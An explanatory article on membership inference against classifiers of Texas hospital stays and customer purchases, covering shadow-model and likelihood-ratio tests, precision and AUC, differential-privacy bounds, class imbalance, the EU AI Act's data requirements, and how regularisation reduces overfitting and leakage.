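# Unrepresentative records and small classes: overfitting and privacy exposure in models of hospital stays and purchases

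## How a trained model can reveal whose records it was trained on

A classifier is a program that assigns each record to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Developers usually build one by gathering records whose class they already know (the training set) and running a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until it classifies most of those records correctly. When the records describe people, this method carries two risks. The program can overfit, meaning that it fits peculiarities of the training set that do not hold in the wider population. Its answers can also compromise privacy by revealing that a particular person's record was in the training set. Both risks tend to be greater for classes with few training records and for records that resemble almost nothing else in the set.

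In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used public records of inpatient stays in Texas to train a classifier that predicts which of the 100 most frequent procedures was a patient's main one. Each record gives the diagnosis, any external cause of injury, and general facts such as age, gender, race, hospital and length of stay, coded as 6,170 yes-or-no features. The training set was 10,000 records chosen at random from 67,330, an average of 100 for each procedure.

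For a new stay, such a classifier returns one hundred probabilities, one per procedure, which add up to one. It might give 0.72 for a hip replacement, 0.11 for the repair of a fracture, and small fractions for the rest. It predicts the procedure with the highest probability. The model's confidence on a record is the probability it gives to the procedure the patient actually had, and this is the figure that matters for privacy. An outsider who can submit records and read the probabilities, but cannot see the parameters, has black-box access. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with white-box access, where the outsider can also see the parameters.

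### Why a model is surer about its training records

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a record. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Each training step takes a small batch of training records and shifts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Training usually goes over the whole set many times. No step uses records outside the training set, so training lowers the loss on an outside record only to the extent that the record resembles those in the set.

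How much a model's answer on a record depends on having trained on it therefore depends on how many similar records the training set holds. Suppose the set holds 400 routine cataract operations on patients of similar age, with similar diagnoses and lengths of stay. Removing one barely changes the parameters, and the model's confidence on the removed patient hardly drops. Now suppose the set also includes a thirty-year-old whose procedure otherwise occurs only among the elderly. Training on that record shifts the parameters towards the right answer for an unusual combination of features. Without it, the model's answer is based on dissimilar cases, and its confidence may be poor. A model has memorised a record when its answer on that record depends strongly on the record having been in the training set.

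Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) note in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that any sufficiently large neural network will, with enough training, classify its whole training set correctly. They cite earlier work in which networks fitted even randomly assigned labels, which left no general pattern to learn. They also trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the losses on individual photographs between models trained with and without them. The losses were much more widely separated for some photographs than for others.

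The generalisation gap measures a model's average advantage on the records it was trained on. It is the model's accuracy on the training set minus its accuracy on new records from the same population, and a large gap is the usual sign of overfitting.

### Turning the difference into a test

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given record is a member of its training set. The idea predates its use on classifiers. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces it to Homer and colleagues, who used published statistics about a genomic dataset to infer whether a particular person's genome was in it. Membership can itself be sensitive. In an example adapted from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), a model is trained only on cancer patients, so learning that someone's record is a member reveals that they have cancer.

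Researchers usually state the task of identifying training records as a game. One party draws a training set from a population, trains a model and tosses a coin. On heads it gives the attacker a record from the training set, and on tails a new record from the same population. The attacker, who may query the model, guesses whether the record was in the training set. The population has to be the same because otherwise the attacker could succeed just by spotting differences between the two groups of people.

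The simplest test labels a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new photographs correctly. The test was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. A loss can be low because the record was in the training set or because the record is easy to classify, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

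An attacker can separate members of the training set from non-members by comparing the target with other models. Shokri and colleagues had the attacker train reference models (they call them shadow models) of the same kind as the target, on similar records. The attacker chooses the training sets and so knows which records are members. Each reference model then processes its own members and an equal number of non-members, and the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two sets of outputs apart. Each class has its own classifier, because the output probabilities depend heavily on the true class. Ten reference models were enough for the hospital stays.

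The likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, makes the comparison record by record. In outline:

1. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. The attacker notes each model's confidence p on the record and converts it to log(p/(1−p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
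3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model once and divides the height of the first curve at the observed value by the height of the second. A ratio above a chosen threshold counts as membership.

In an invented example using the same patient of thirty, models trained with the record give converted values centred on 3 (a confidence of about 0.95), models trained without it give values centred on 0 (a confidence of 0.5), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's confidence is 0.92, the ratio is about 17, which is strong evidence of membership. For a cataract patient, the two curves might centre on 3.1 and 3.0, and the same confidence would give a ratio of about 0.94, which is no evidence of membership. The loss test would treat the two patients alike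 because the target model's confidence is the same for both.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of statistics, guarantees that no test with the same rate of false alarms finds more members than this one, provided the curves describe the models correctly. The test takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their datasets. A version that takes less computation omits the models trained with the record and checks only whether the target's confidence is surprisingly high for a non-member. Knolle and colleagues used a later variant of the test that needs only one or two reference models.

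### Measuring how well a test works

Suppose a test examines 10,000 hospital stays, of which 1,000 are members, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the test finds, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the test flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, here 200 of 290, or 69%.

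Precision depends on how common members are among the candidates. With 1,000 non-members instead of 9,000, the same test would raise ten false alarms and its precision would be 95%. With 99,000, it would raise 990 and its precision would fall to 17%. Shokri and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing scores 0.5 in their results. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) consider that proportion far too favorable to the attacker. They assume that members make up 10% of candidates and count a test as reliable only if its precision reaches 95%, which the test in the table does not. In a companion experiment, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that the precision of the likelihood-ratio test often dropped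 well below its near-perfect published level when members were that scarce and the attacker had to set the threshold from reference models alone. But the right proportion depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who knew that a stay was among the 67,330 in the Texas set would start with a probability of about 15% that it was a member.

Any test with an adjustable threshold can miss fewer members if it accepts more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Knolle and colleagues also compute it for a single record, as the probability that a model trained with the record gives it a higher confidence than a model trained without it. In the invented figures above, the AUC is 0.98 for the patient of thirty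 and 0.53 for the cataract patient.

An AUC computed over a whole dataset can hide the cases that matter most. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time on anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first seriously harms a few people and the second is useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the simple loss test found almost none of the CIFAR-10 members and the likelihood-ratio test found 8.4%, even though their average accuracy differed by only about four percentage points. The measure also does not depend on how common members are.

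### A limit that holds for every test

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure that includes random noise. Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every set of possible outcomes, the probability of landing in that set after training on either training set is at most e^ε times the probability after training on the other, plus δ. Applied to the set of trained models on which a membership test would flag the record, this means that the test's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved that the definition is equivalent to limits of this kind on false positives and false negatives. With ε = 1 and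 a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 3 it can find up to 20%, and with ε = 5 the product exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer restricts anything at that rate. Auditors also use the rule in reverse, as *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) does for models of networks. If a test beats the limit for a given ε, on enough trials to rule out luck, the true privacy loss is larger than that ε. The test in the table would put ε at 3 or more.

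### The warning about scarce and unusual records

The worry about scarcity goes back to the same paper by Shokri and colleagues, presented at a security conference in 2017. Google and Amazon were then selling machine learning as a service, in which a customer uploaded a dataset and received a model whose type and workings the company kept hidden. Besides the hospital stays, Shokri and colleagues studied the shopping histories of 197,324 customers, each recorded as a list of which of 600 products the customer had bought. Membership inference worked against models of both. In discussing remedies, they criticise the services for not telling customers about the risks of overfitting, or about the harm that may come from models trained on inadequate data, for example data "with unrepresentative records or too few representatives for certain classes".

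The phrase appears in parentheses, and the sentence around it does not specify the harm, which could be poor predictions for the people in question, disclosure that their records were in the training data, or both. The paper treats the two as closely related, saying that a model which overfits a class also leaks more about it, but it adds that overfitting is not the only cause of leakage. Later work supports this caveat. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that a large generalisation gap is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference to succeed. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 models had a gap of about 10 percentage points and models for ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, had a gap of about 35, yet the CIFAR-10 models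 were easier to attack at very low false-positive rates.

The generalisation gap is an average over records, whereas exposure, the reliability of membership inference, can differ between records, people, classes or groups. The 2017 warning therefore raises three questions about a shortage of examples: how far it causes overfitting, how far it causes exposure, and whether that exposure is anything more than overfitting.

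## Unrepresentative records, small classes and small groups

Shokri and colleagues use both "unrepresentative records" and "too few representatives" in their warning, but "representative" has a different sense in each phrase. An unrepresentative record differs from most others, while a class has too few representatives if too few records carry its label, however ordinary those records are. People who call a whole dataset unrepresentative usually mean that it does not match the population.

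### What a representative sample is

The term "representative" has long been disputed. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces its history to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-designed sample could stand in for a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what people meant by the word. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six uses Kruskal and Mosteller found: unsupported praise for the data, the absence of any force that biased the selection, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a placeholder for a sampling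 method described later.

In data for a classifier, the aims of miniature and coverage conflict. A miniature contains each kind of record in the same proportion as the population, while coverage requires some records of every relevant kind, in any proportion. If one hospital stay in 2,000 involves a certain operation, a miniature of 10,000 stays includes five such stays, while a dataset built for coverage might include 200. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. Coverage appeared in 61% of the papers and the miniature in 14%, and ten papers contained a bare assertion that their data were representative.

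Here, a faithful sample is one that matches the population's proportions, or one drawn by a procedure that matches them on average. Individual draws can miss that average widely for small classes. A random draw of 10,000 stays contains five of the rare operations on average, but about one draw in eight contains two or fewer. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a fixed number from each class separately. It also lets the statistician deliberately draw a disproportionate sample and correct for it with weights when estimating figures for the population. Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper helped establish the technique, used "representative" to describe the sampling method rather than the sample, so a representative method could still produce a disproportionate sample.

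A sample is also representative only of a particular population. The hospital training set was drawn at random from a pool of stays and was representative of that pool, but the pool covered only the most frequent procedures. The set therefore left out the rarest operations in Texas hospitals. Any classes in it that were still small were small because they had few stays in the pool or because the random draw happened to include few of them.

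### Four situations that the word runs together

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes two faults that people often group together as biased data. Selection bias means that the training data are distributed differently from the population. Representation bias means that the training data contain too few examples from some part of the range of possible records. It can occur without selection bias. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the population, a model trained on a sample that matches the population exactly will still probably be less reliable for that group.

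That distinction is sound, but it groups together some cases that need different remedies. A shortage can involve a label or a feature, and it can affect one record or many.

| Situation | Hospital example | Purchase example | Would a more faithful sample help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class, equally rare in the sample | An operation that occurs in one stay in 2,000 | A shopping style that one customer in 2,000 follows, such as buying little but home-brewing supplies | No |
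| Common class, under-sampled | Births, when most records come from hospitals without maternity wards | A style common among older customers, when the retailer collects records through a phone app | Yes |
| Odd record in a large class | A cataract patient of thirty among hundreds of elderly ones | A customer in the large family-groceries class with a combination of products that nobody else bought | No |
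| Small group spread over large classes | Patients with one uncommon kind of insurance, admitted for all the usual procedures | Customers on a gluten-free diet, who occur in every shopping style | No, if the group already has its proper share |

Of the problems in this section, sampling records in their true proportions fixes only under-sampling. Suppose births account for 10% of stays in a region but only 0.2% of a training set of 10,000. A proportional sample of the same size would raise their number from 20 to about 1,000. Suresh and Guttag describe several ways in which such gaps arise. Smartphone data can miss older and poorer people, and medical data on a condition may exist only for patients whom doctors thought ill enough to screen further. Developers may also train a model on data from one population and use it on another, such as training it in Boston and using it in Indianapolis.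 Proportional sampling has a small drawback, because with the total fixed at 10,000, the additional births displace other records and every other class shrinks by about a tenth.

A second sample of the same size that keeps the population's proportions is expected to contain as many cases of a rare class as the first. A larger sample would contain more, and 100,000 stays would include about 50 of the operations that occur once in 2,000. But there may not be enough records. At that rate, all 67,330 stays in the Texas set would contain only about 34. A developer can also take every rare case and only some of the common ones, but the sample then matches the population less closely. Anyone who asks for "more representative data" here is therefore asking for two incompatible things, more rare cases and a closer match to the population.

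Odd records survive faithful sampling for a different reason, which is that variables can combine in more ways than a sample can cover. Kiaer compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents throughout. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal universal representativeness, a proportionate match on every variable at once, and point out that it is impossible because the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, a hundred times the number of records in the hospital training set, and each hospital stay has 6,170 such features. Some records will have no close neighbour in any sample of realistic size, and a faithful sample includes them about as often as they occur. The exception is a record that is odd only because of how the data were collected. If young cataract patients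 are fairly common but go to a clinic that contributed no records, the patient of thirty is odd only in this training set, and better sampling would supply the missing neighbours.

A small group can go unnoticed when none of the classes is small. A group that makes up 5% of 10,000 stays has 500 records, but if they are spread evenly over 100 procedures, only five of them fall under each procedure. Whether this matters depends on how much the group's records differ from others in the same class. If patients with an uncommon type of insurance have the same ages, diagnoses and lengths of stay as everyone else, the model can learn about them from the other patients' records. If they differ, each class contains a few somewhat unusual records. Developers who try to balance several attributes at once soon have too few people in each category. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project to balance the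 demographics of ImageNet that could balance only one attribute at a time, because categories such as race combined with gender had too few pictures. Small size alone does not establish that a group is more exposed, so Knolle and colleagues measured the exposure of patient groups directly.

### Measuring how small a class is

The number of examples per class, S, is the number of training records with a given label. In a training set with N records and C classes, the average S is N/C, which is 100 for the hospital stays. The average does not show how small the smallest class is, so researchers also report the imbalance factor, β, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

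To study imbalance in a controlled way, Hu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, cut down balanced collections of photographs so that the classes, ranked from largest to smallest, had sizes given by

S_k = S_1 × β^(−(k−1)/(C−1)),

where S_k is the size of the k-th largest class. The exponent runs from 0 for the largest class to −1 for the smallest, so the smallest has S_1/β records, and each class is smaller than the one before it by the same percentage. They call classes with 100 or more records head classes and those with 20 or fewer tail classes.

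Take 10,000 records, 100 classes and an imbalance factor of 100. Each class is then 100^(−1/99), or about 0.9545, times the size of the one before. Adding up the hundred successive powers of this ratio, starting from 1, gives 21.79, so the largest class has 10,000/21.79, or about 459 records, and the smallest about 5. The classes divide as follows:

| Records in the class | Number of classes | Records in total | Share of all records |
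|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 33 | about 7,920 | 79% |
| More than 20, fewer than 100 | 35 | about 1,750 | 17% |
| 20 or fewer | 32 | about 330 | 3% |

(The formula gives fractional sizes. Rounding to whole records changes one class from 20.3 to 20 and makes the last count 33.) The average class still has 100 records, but the median class has about 46. Nearly a third of the classes together hold 3% of the records. If new records arrive in the same proportions, a model could misclassify every new record in those classes and lose only about three percentage points of overall accuracy.

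The imbalance factor does not measure how few records the smallest class has. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would leave the factor at 100 but give the smallest class 46 records. The photographs that Hu, Pang and colleagues used show that comparing factors can be misleading. Their version of CIFAR-10 with a factor of 500 had 2,500 pictures in its largest class and five in its smallest. Their version of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, had a factor of 50, with 250 pictures in its largest class and also five in its smallest. A CIFAR-10 version with a factor of 100 had 25 in its smallest class. The smallest classes were the most exposed in these experiments, so S is worth reporting alongside β.

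There is also no reason to expect the frequencies of real operations or shopping styles to follow this curve, which is used because it is convenient for experiments. And since S, C and β are all based on label counts, none of them reflects whether a record is unusual or belongs to a small group. The 30-year-old cataract patient, for example, has an unusual record but belongs to a class with hundreds of members.

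### A class with one member

The definitions work less well when S is 1, meaning that the smallest class has only one record. That class still meets the minimum for coverage, since the sample includes something from every class. The imbalance factor equals the size of the largest class. Removing that one record makes the factor undefined, because its denominator becomes zero.

A sample cannot be a miniature of the population with respect to a class whose proportionate share is less than one record. Suppose surgeons performed an operation once among 67,330 stays and a researcher draws 10,000 of them. The operation's proportionate share is 0.15 of a record, but the sample contains either one such record, which over-represents the operation nearly sevenfold, or none.

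A developer who has only one record of a class also cannot tell from the training set whether the class is rare or under-sampled. The record might be the only such operation in the state or one of thousands that the hospitals failed to send. Only outside knowledge of the population can show which is true. The generalisation gap for the class is just as hard to measure. Setting the record aside for testing leaves no example of the class to train on, and if the population contains no other case, there are no new records to test on.

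Memorisation is almost unavoidable when only one training record has a particular label, such as the code for an operation. A model trained from scratch without that record has no example of the label and no reason to give it a substantial probability. If a model trained with the record classifies it correctly, that answer depends on the record having been there, even if the patient's age and diagnosis are quite ordinary. An outsider may not need a membership test to learn that the patient was in the training data. If the developer took the list of classes from that data, the label's presence among the model's possible answers reveals that it included somebody with that operation, and an outsider who knows that only one person had it can identify them. Using a standard list of procedure codes would avoid this disclosure.

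### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European Union law also uses the word "representative", without specifying which of its meanings applies. Article 10 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, a legal category covering certain listed uses and certain regulated products. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training, validating and testing such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural or other setting of use. A combination of datasets may meet these requirements even if no single dataset does. Providers must also examine the data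 for harmful biases, assess whether they have enough data, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The Commission's summary of the article omits the words "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", but the summary is not binding.

The article sets no minimum S. Its references to gaps and to the setting of use clearly cover an under-sampled class. Whether it covers a rare class is less clear, since a faithful sample might count as representative and still lack the statistical properties that the affected patients need. The article offers little for a single odd record, because it addresses faulty or discriminatory results and does not mention membership inference. Data-protection law still applies to personal data alongside the Act.

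As of December 2026 these requirements do not yet apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the regulated products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market by the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

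The same regulation left the requirement for representative data unchanged but moved a related provision from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. A developer often cannot tell whether a small group is under-sampled without knowing who belongs to it, and attributes such as ethnicity are among the special categories of data that European law protects most strictly. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

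## Overfitting and what the hospital-stay and purchase experiments showed

A classifier trained on only a few examples of a class can find many patterns that fit all of them, and most of those patterns will be coincidences. Suppose a retailer's training set contains five customers with a certain shopping style, and half of all customers buy rice, whatever their style. Buying rice then reveals nothing about style, but by chance all five customers may buy it, or none may. Each of these outcomes has probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32, so the probability of one or the other is 1/16. If the records cover 600 products that, like rice, half of customers buy regardless of style, about 37 will seem to characterise the style. With ten examples, about one product would, and with 20 the expected number falls to about 0.001.

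Few real products sell to half of all customers, but rarer products cause the same trouble. If 5% of customers buy each of 600 products, the probability that two or more of five customers from one style buy a given product is about 2%, so about 14 of the products will look at least eight times as popular within the style as outside it. With 20 examples, the probability that a given product looks that popular is about three in a million.

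Training lowers the loss on the training records, and accidental patterns help with this as much as real ones. Each of the five training customers matches all 37 accidental products, while a new customer matches about half of them, whether or not they have the same style. Giving weight to these products therefore raises the model's confidence on the five members without helping it recognise anyone else. This is overfitting, and a membership test detects the extra confidence. A class with hundreds of examples has few accidental patterns in single features, but a model with enough parameters can still fit a combination of features that identifies one person.

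### How the 2017 experiments worked

Shokri and colleagues took their hospital records from files that the Texas health department released for 2006 to 2009. The purchase records came from a public contest to design coupon promotions. The researchers reduced each customer's year of transactions to which products the customer had bought, discarding quantities, dates and shops.

The purchase data had no classes, so Shokri and colleagues created them by clustering, which groups similar records. They divided the customers in five ways, into 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 shopping styles. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) followed the same steps and names the method as K-means, which assigns each record to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. A shopping style is therefore a region of the data, not a label that anyone had given a customer. If the clustering used the same product lists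 as the classifier, as the description suggests, an exact rule connects each record to its class. The classifier's errors on new customers then reflect its failure to find that rule from 10,000 examples, not ambiguous or mistaken labels. Clustering also leaves the classes unequal in size, and some styles had fewer than 30 training records.

The hospital data are harder to reconstruct. Salem and colleagues left them out of their experiments because the published account gave too little detail about how the records were prepared.

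For each main experiment, Shokri and colleagues uploaded 10,000 randomly chosen records to Google's prediction service, which offered no settings to adjust. They used the same service and other records to train the reference models for the membership test, with 20 models for the purchase data. For comparison, they included three other datasets: Adult, census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; MNIST, images of handwritten digits; and a smaller set of location check-ins in Bangkok, clustered into 30 types of visitor. Guessing membership would give a precision of 0.5 on every dataset.

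| Google-trained model | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
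| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Locations | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |

When the gap between training and test accuracy was close to zero, the attack did little better than guessing, and across the five purchase models its precision rose with the gap. The training set stayed the same size, so more classes also meant fewer examples in each, and these results don't separate the effect of the gap from that of class size. The size of the gap also predicted the size of the leak poorly. From 20 to 50 shopping styles, the gap grew by 0.09 while precision rose by 0.27. The location model had a slightly larger gap than the model with 50 styles and far fewer examples per class, yet the attack on it was much less precise.

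The hospital model overfitted less than the purchase models, since it misclassified a third of its own training records. Overall precision was 0.657, but it varied widely between procedures, exceeding 0.7 for half of them and 0.85 for more than 20.

To look for the source of such differences, Shokri and colleagues plotted the attack's precision on each class against the class's share of the training set and its generalisation gap. Precision was generally lower for classes with more of the data and higher for classes with larger gaps, though they describe the relationship with class size as more complex. The plots are consistent with the explanation based on accidental patterns. But because small classes also tend to have large gaps, the plots do not test that explanation, and they cannot show whether small class size adds to exposure beyond the effect of the gap.

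One version of the attack did worse on small classes. It was designed for an attacker who has no similar records for training reference models and so invents them. The attacker starts with a random customer, changes some of the purchases, and keeps a change if it raises the target model's confidence that the customer belongs to a chosen class. Once that class is the model's top prediction, with confidence above 0.2, the attacker can add the invented customer to the reference models' training data. Each record took an average of 156 queries. Against the model with 100 shopping styles, the attack still had an overall precision of 0.896, but it found only 53% of members.

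For a few classes, however, the attack's precision was below 0.1, far worse than guessing. Each of these classes had fewer than 60 records, less than 0.6% of the training set. Shokri and colleagues explain that the target model had seen too few examples to be confident about such classes, so the search could not find convincing imitation records. The attack failed for lack of good imitations, which may be easy to get another way. An attacker who knew only how popular each product was, and invented customers by drawing each purchase independently, reached an overall precision of 0.795 and found 99% of members. The failed searches are therefore weak evidence that people in small classes are safer.

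### What the gap alone gives an attacker

The gap can be turned into an attack without any reference models. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed a rule that queries the model once and calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. Half of the records in the test are members, and the rule is right about them as often as the model is right on its training set. The other half are new records, and the rule is right about them as often as the model is wrong. Its expected accuracy is therefore

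½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × gap.

Their theorem is more general and covers any loss with an upper limit B. The attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) then equals the gap in average loss divided by B. If a correct answer counts as a loss of 0 and a wrong answer as a loss of 1, this gives the rule above, and the advantage equals the generalisation gap. The result holds for any type of model and any training method.

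For the Google model with 100 shopping styles, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.67. Shokri and colleagues' attack had a precision of 0.935 and found 99.4% of members, which amounts to an accuracy of 0.96 when members and non-members are equally common. For the hospital stays, the formula gives 0.58, and they report over 0.70. In both cases, the attack used the model's probabilities as well as whether its prediction was correct.

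An accuracy of 0.67 also overstates the harm that the simple rule could do. On the purchase model, the rule flags nearly every member, but also the 66% of non-members whom the model classifies correctly, so an attacker who needed to be sure about one customer would learn little from it. The theorem guarantees only that an overfitted model leaks some information, which may be too little to identify anyone with confidence.

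The same arithmetic holds within a single class, provided the members and non-members both come from that class. If a model correctly classifies all five training examples of a rare operation but only one in five new cases, the rule is right 90% of the time for that operation, even if the model's overall gap is small. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports results for individual classes from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The attack was right 84.5% of the time in a class with a gap of 0.41 and 73.4% of the time in a class with a gap of 0.17. As expected, it did better in the class with the larger gap, but it again far exceeded the formula, which gives 70% and 58%.

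Yeom and colleagues also tried a slightly finer rule, which classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. On CIFAR-100, this rule and the 2017 attack both found over 99% of members, but the rule's precision was 0.874, compared with more than 0.99 for the 2017 attack. An attacker with no reference models could therefore exploit much of the leak knowing only the published average training loss.

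### What happened when the researchers reduced overfitting

If overfitting causes the leak, reducing it should help. Shokri and colleagues tested this on their own neural networks because the commercial services gave them too little control. Some of the remedies they tried only limited the model's output, by returning fewer probabilities, rounding them, or using a high "temperature", a setting that makes the probabilities more even. L2 regularisation instead changed the training, by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In the table, "attack" is the accuracy of the membership test.

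| Remedy | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Three highest probabilities only | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Probabilities rounded to one digit | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Temperature of 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Predicted class only, no probabilities | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
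| L2 penalty, 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| L2 penalty, 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L2 penalty, strongest tried | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

(The strongest penalty was 0.01 for the purchases and 0.005 for the hospital stays.)

A moderate penalty raised accuracy on new purchases from 0.66 to 0.72 and cut the attack's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77. The hospital-stay model's accuracy rose only slightly, but the attack's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Up to this strength, the penalty improved privacy without making the models less accurate. With the strongest penalty, the attack did little better than guessing, but the hospital model lost more than a third of its accuracy.

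The penalty suppresses accidental patterns because its size does not depend on how many records a parameter helps to classify. A parameter that fits an accidental pattern shared by five customers lowers the loss on only those five, and that reduction may be smaller than the penalty. The penalty will also tend to suppress a real pattern if only five training customers display it. The figures above are averages over all classes, so they do not show whether results improved for small classes.

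When the attacker saw only the predicted class, without the probabilities, the attack's accuracy was 0.66 for the purchases and 0.73 for the hospital stays. Since training accuracy cannot exceed 1, the formula of Yeom and colleagues gives at most 0.67 and about 0.73 for these models. The gap between training and test accuracy could therefore explain roughly all of this attack's success, and the rest of the original attack's success came from the probabilities.

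Salem and colleagues got a similar benefit from dropout, which randomly removes some of a network's connections at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. On CIFAR-100, dropout cut the attack's precision from 0.95 to 0.61, while the model's accuracy fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. With 100 shopping styles, dropout improved accuracy on new customers.

### Whether overfitting is the cause

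The best evidence that overfitting is to blame comes from experiments that vary only the training and keep the data and type of network the same. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the 100 shopping styles in nine ways and measured the attacker's best advantage with tests that use no reference models. Six of the nine appear here, in percentage points where appropriate.

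| Training | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| No remedy | 87.5% | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| L2 penalty, 0.0005 | 89.3% | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| L2 penalty, 0.001 | 88.4% | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| L2 penalty, 0.005 | 76.2% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Early stopping ends training before the model fits the training set too closely. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct class slightly less than full confidence, and here it made matters worse. The nine models rank in the same order by gap as by the attacker's advantage. The theorem shows that the gap is also the advantage of the simplest attack, so in most of these models it accounts for more than half of the measured leak. However, the tests were weak, and the agreement concerns average exposure.

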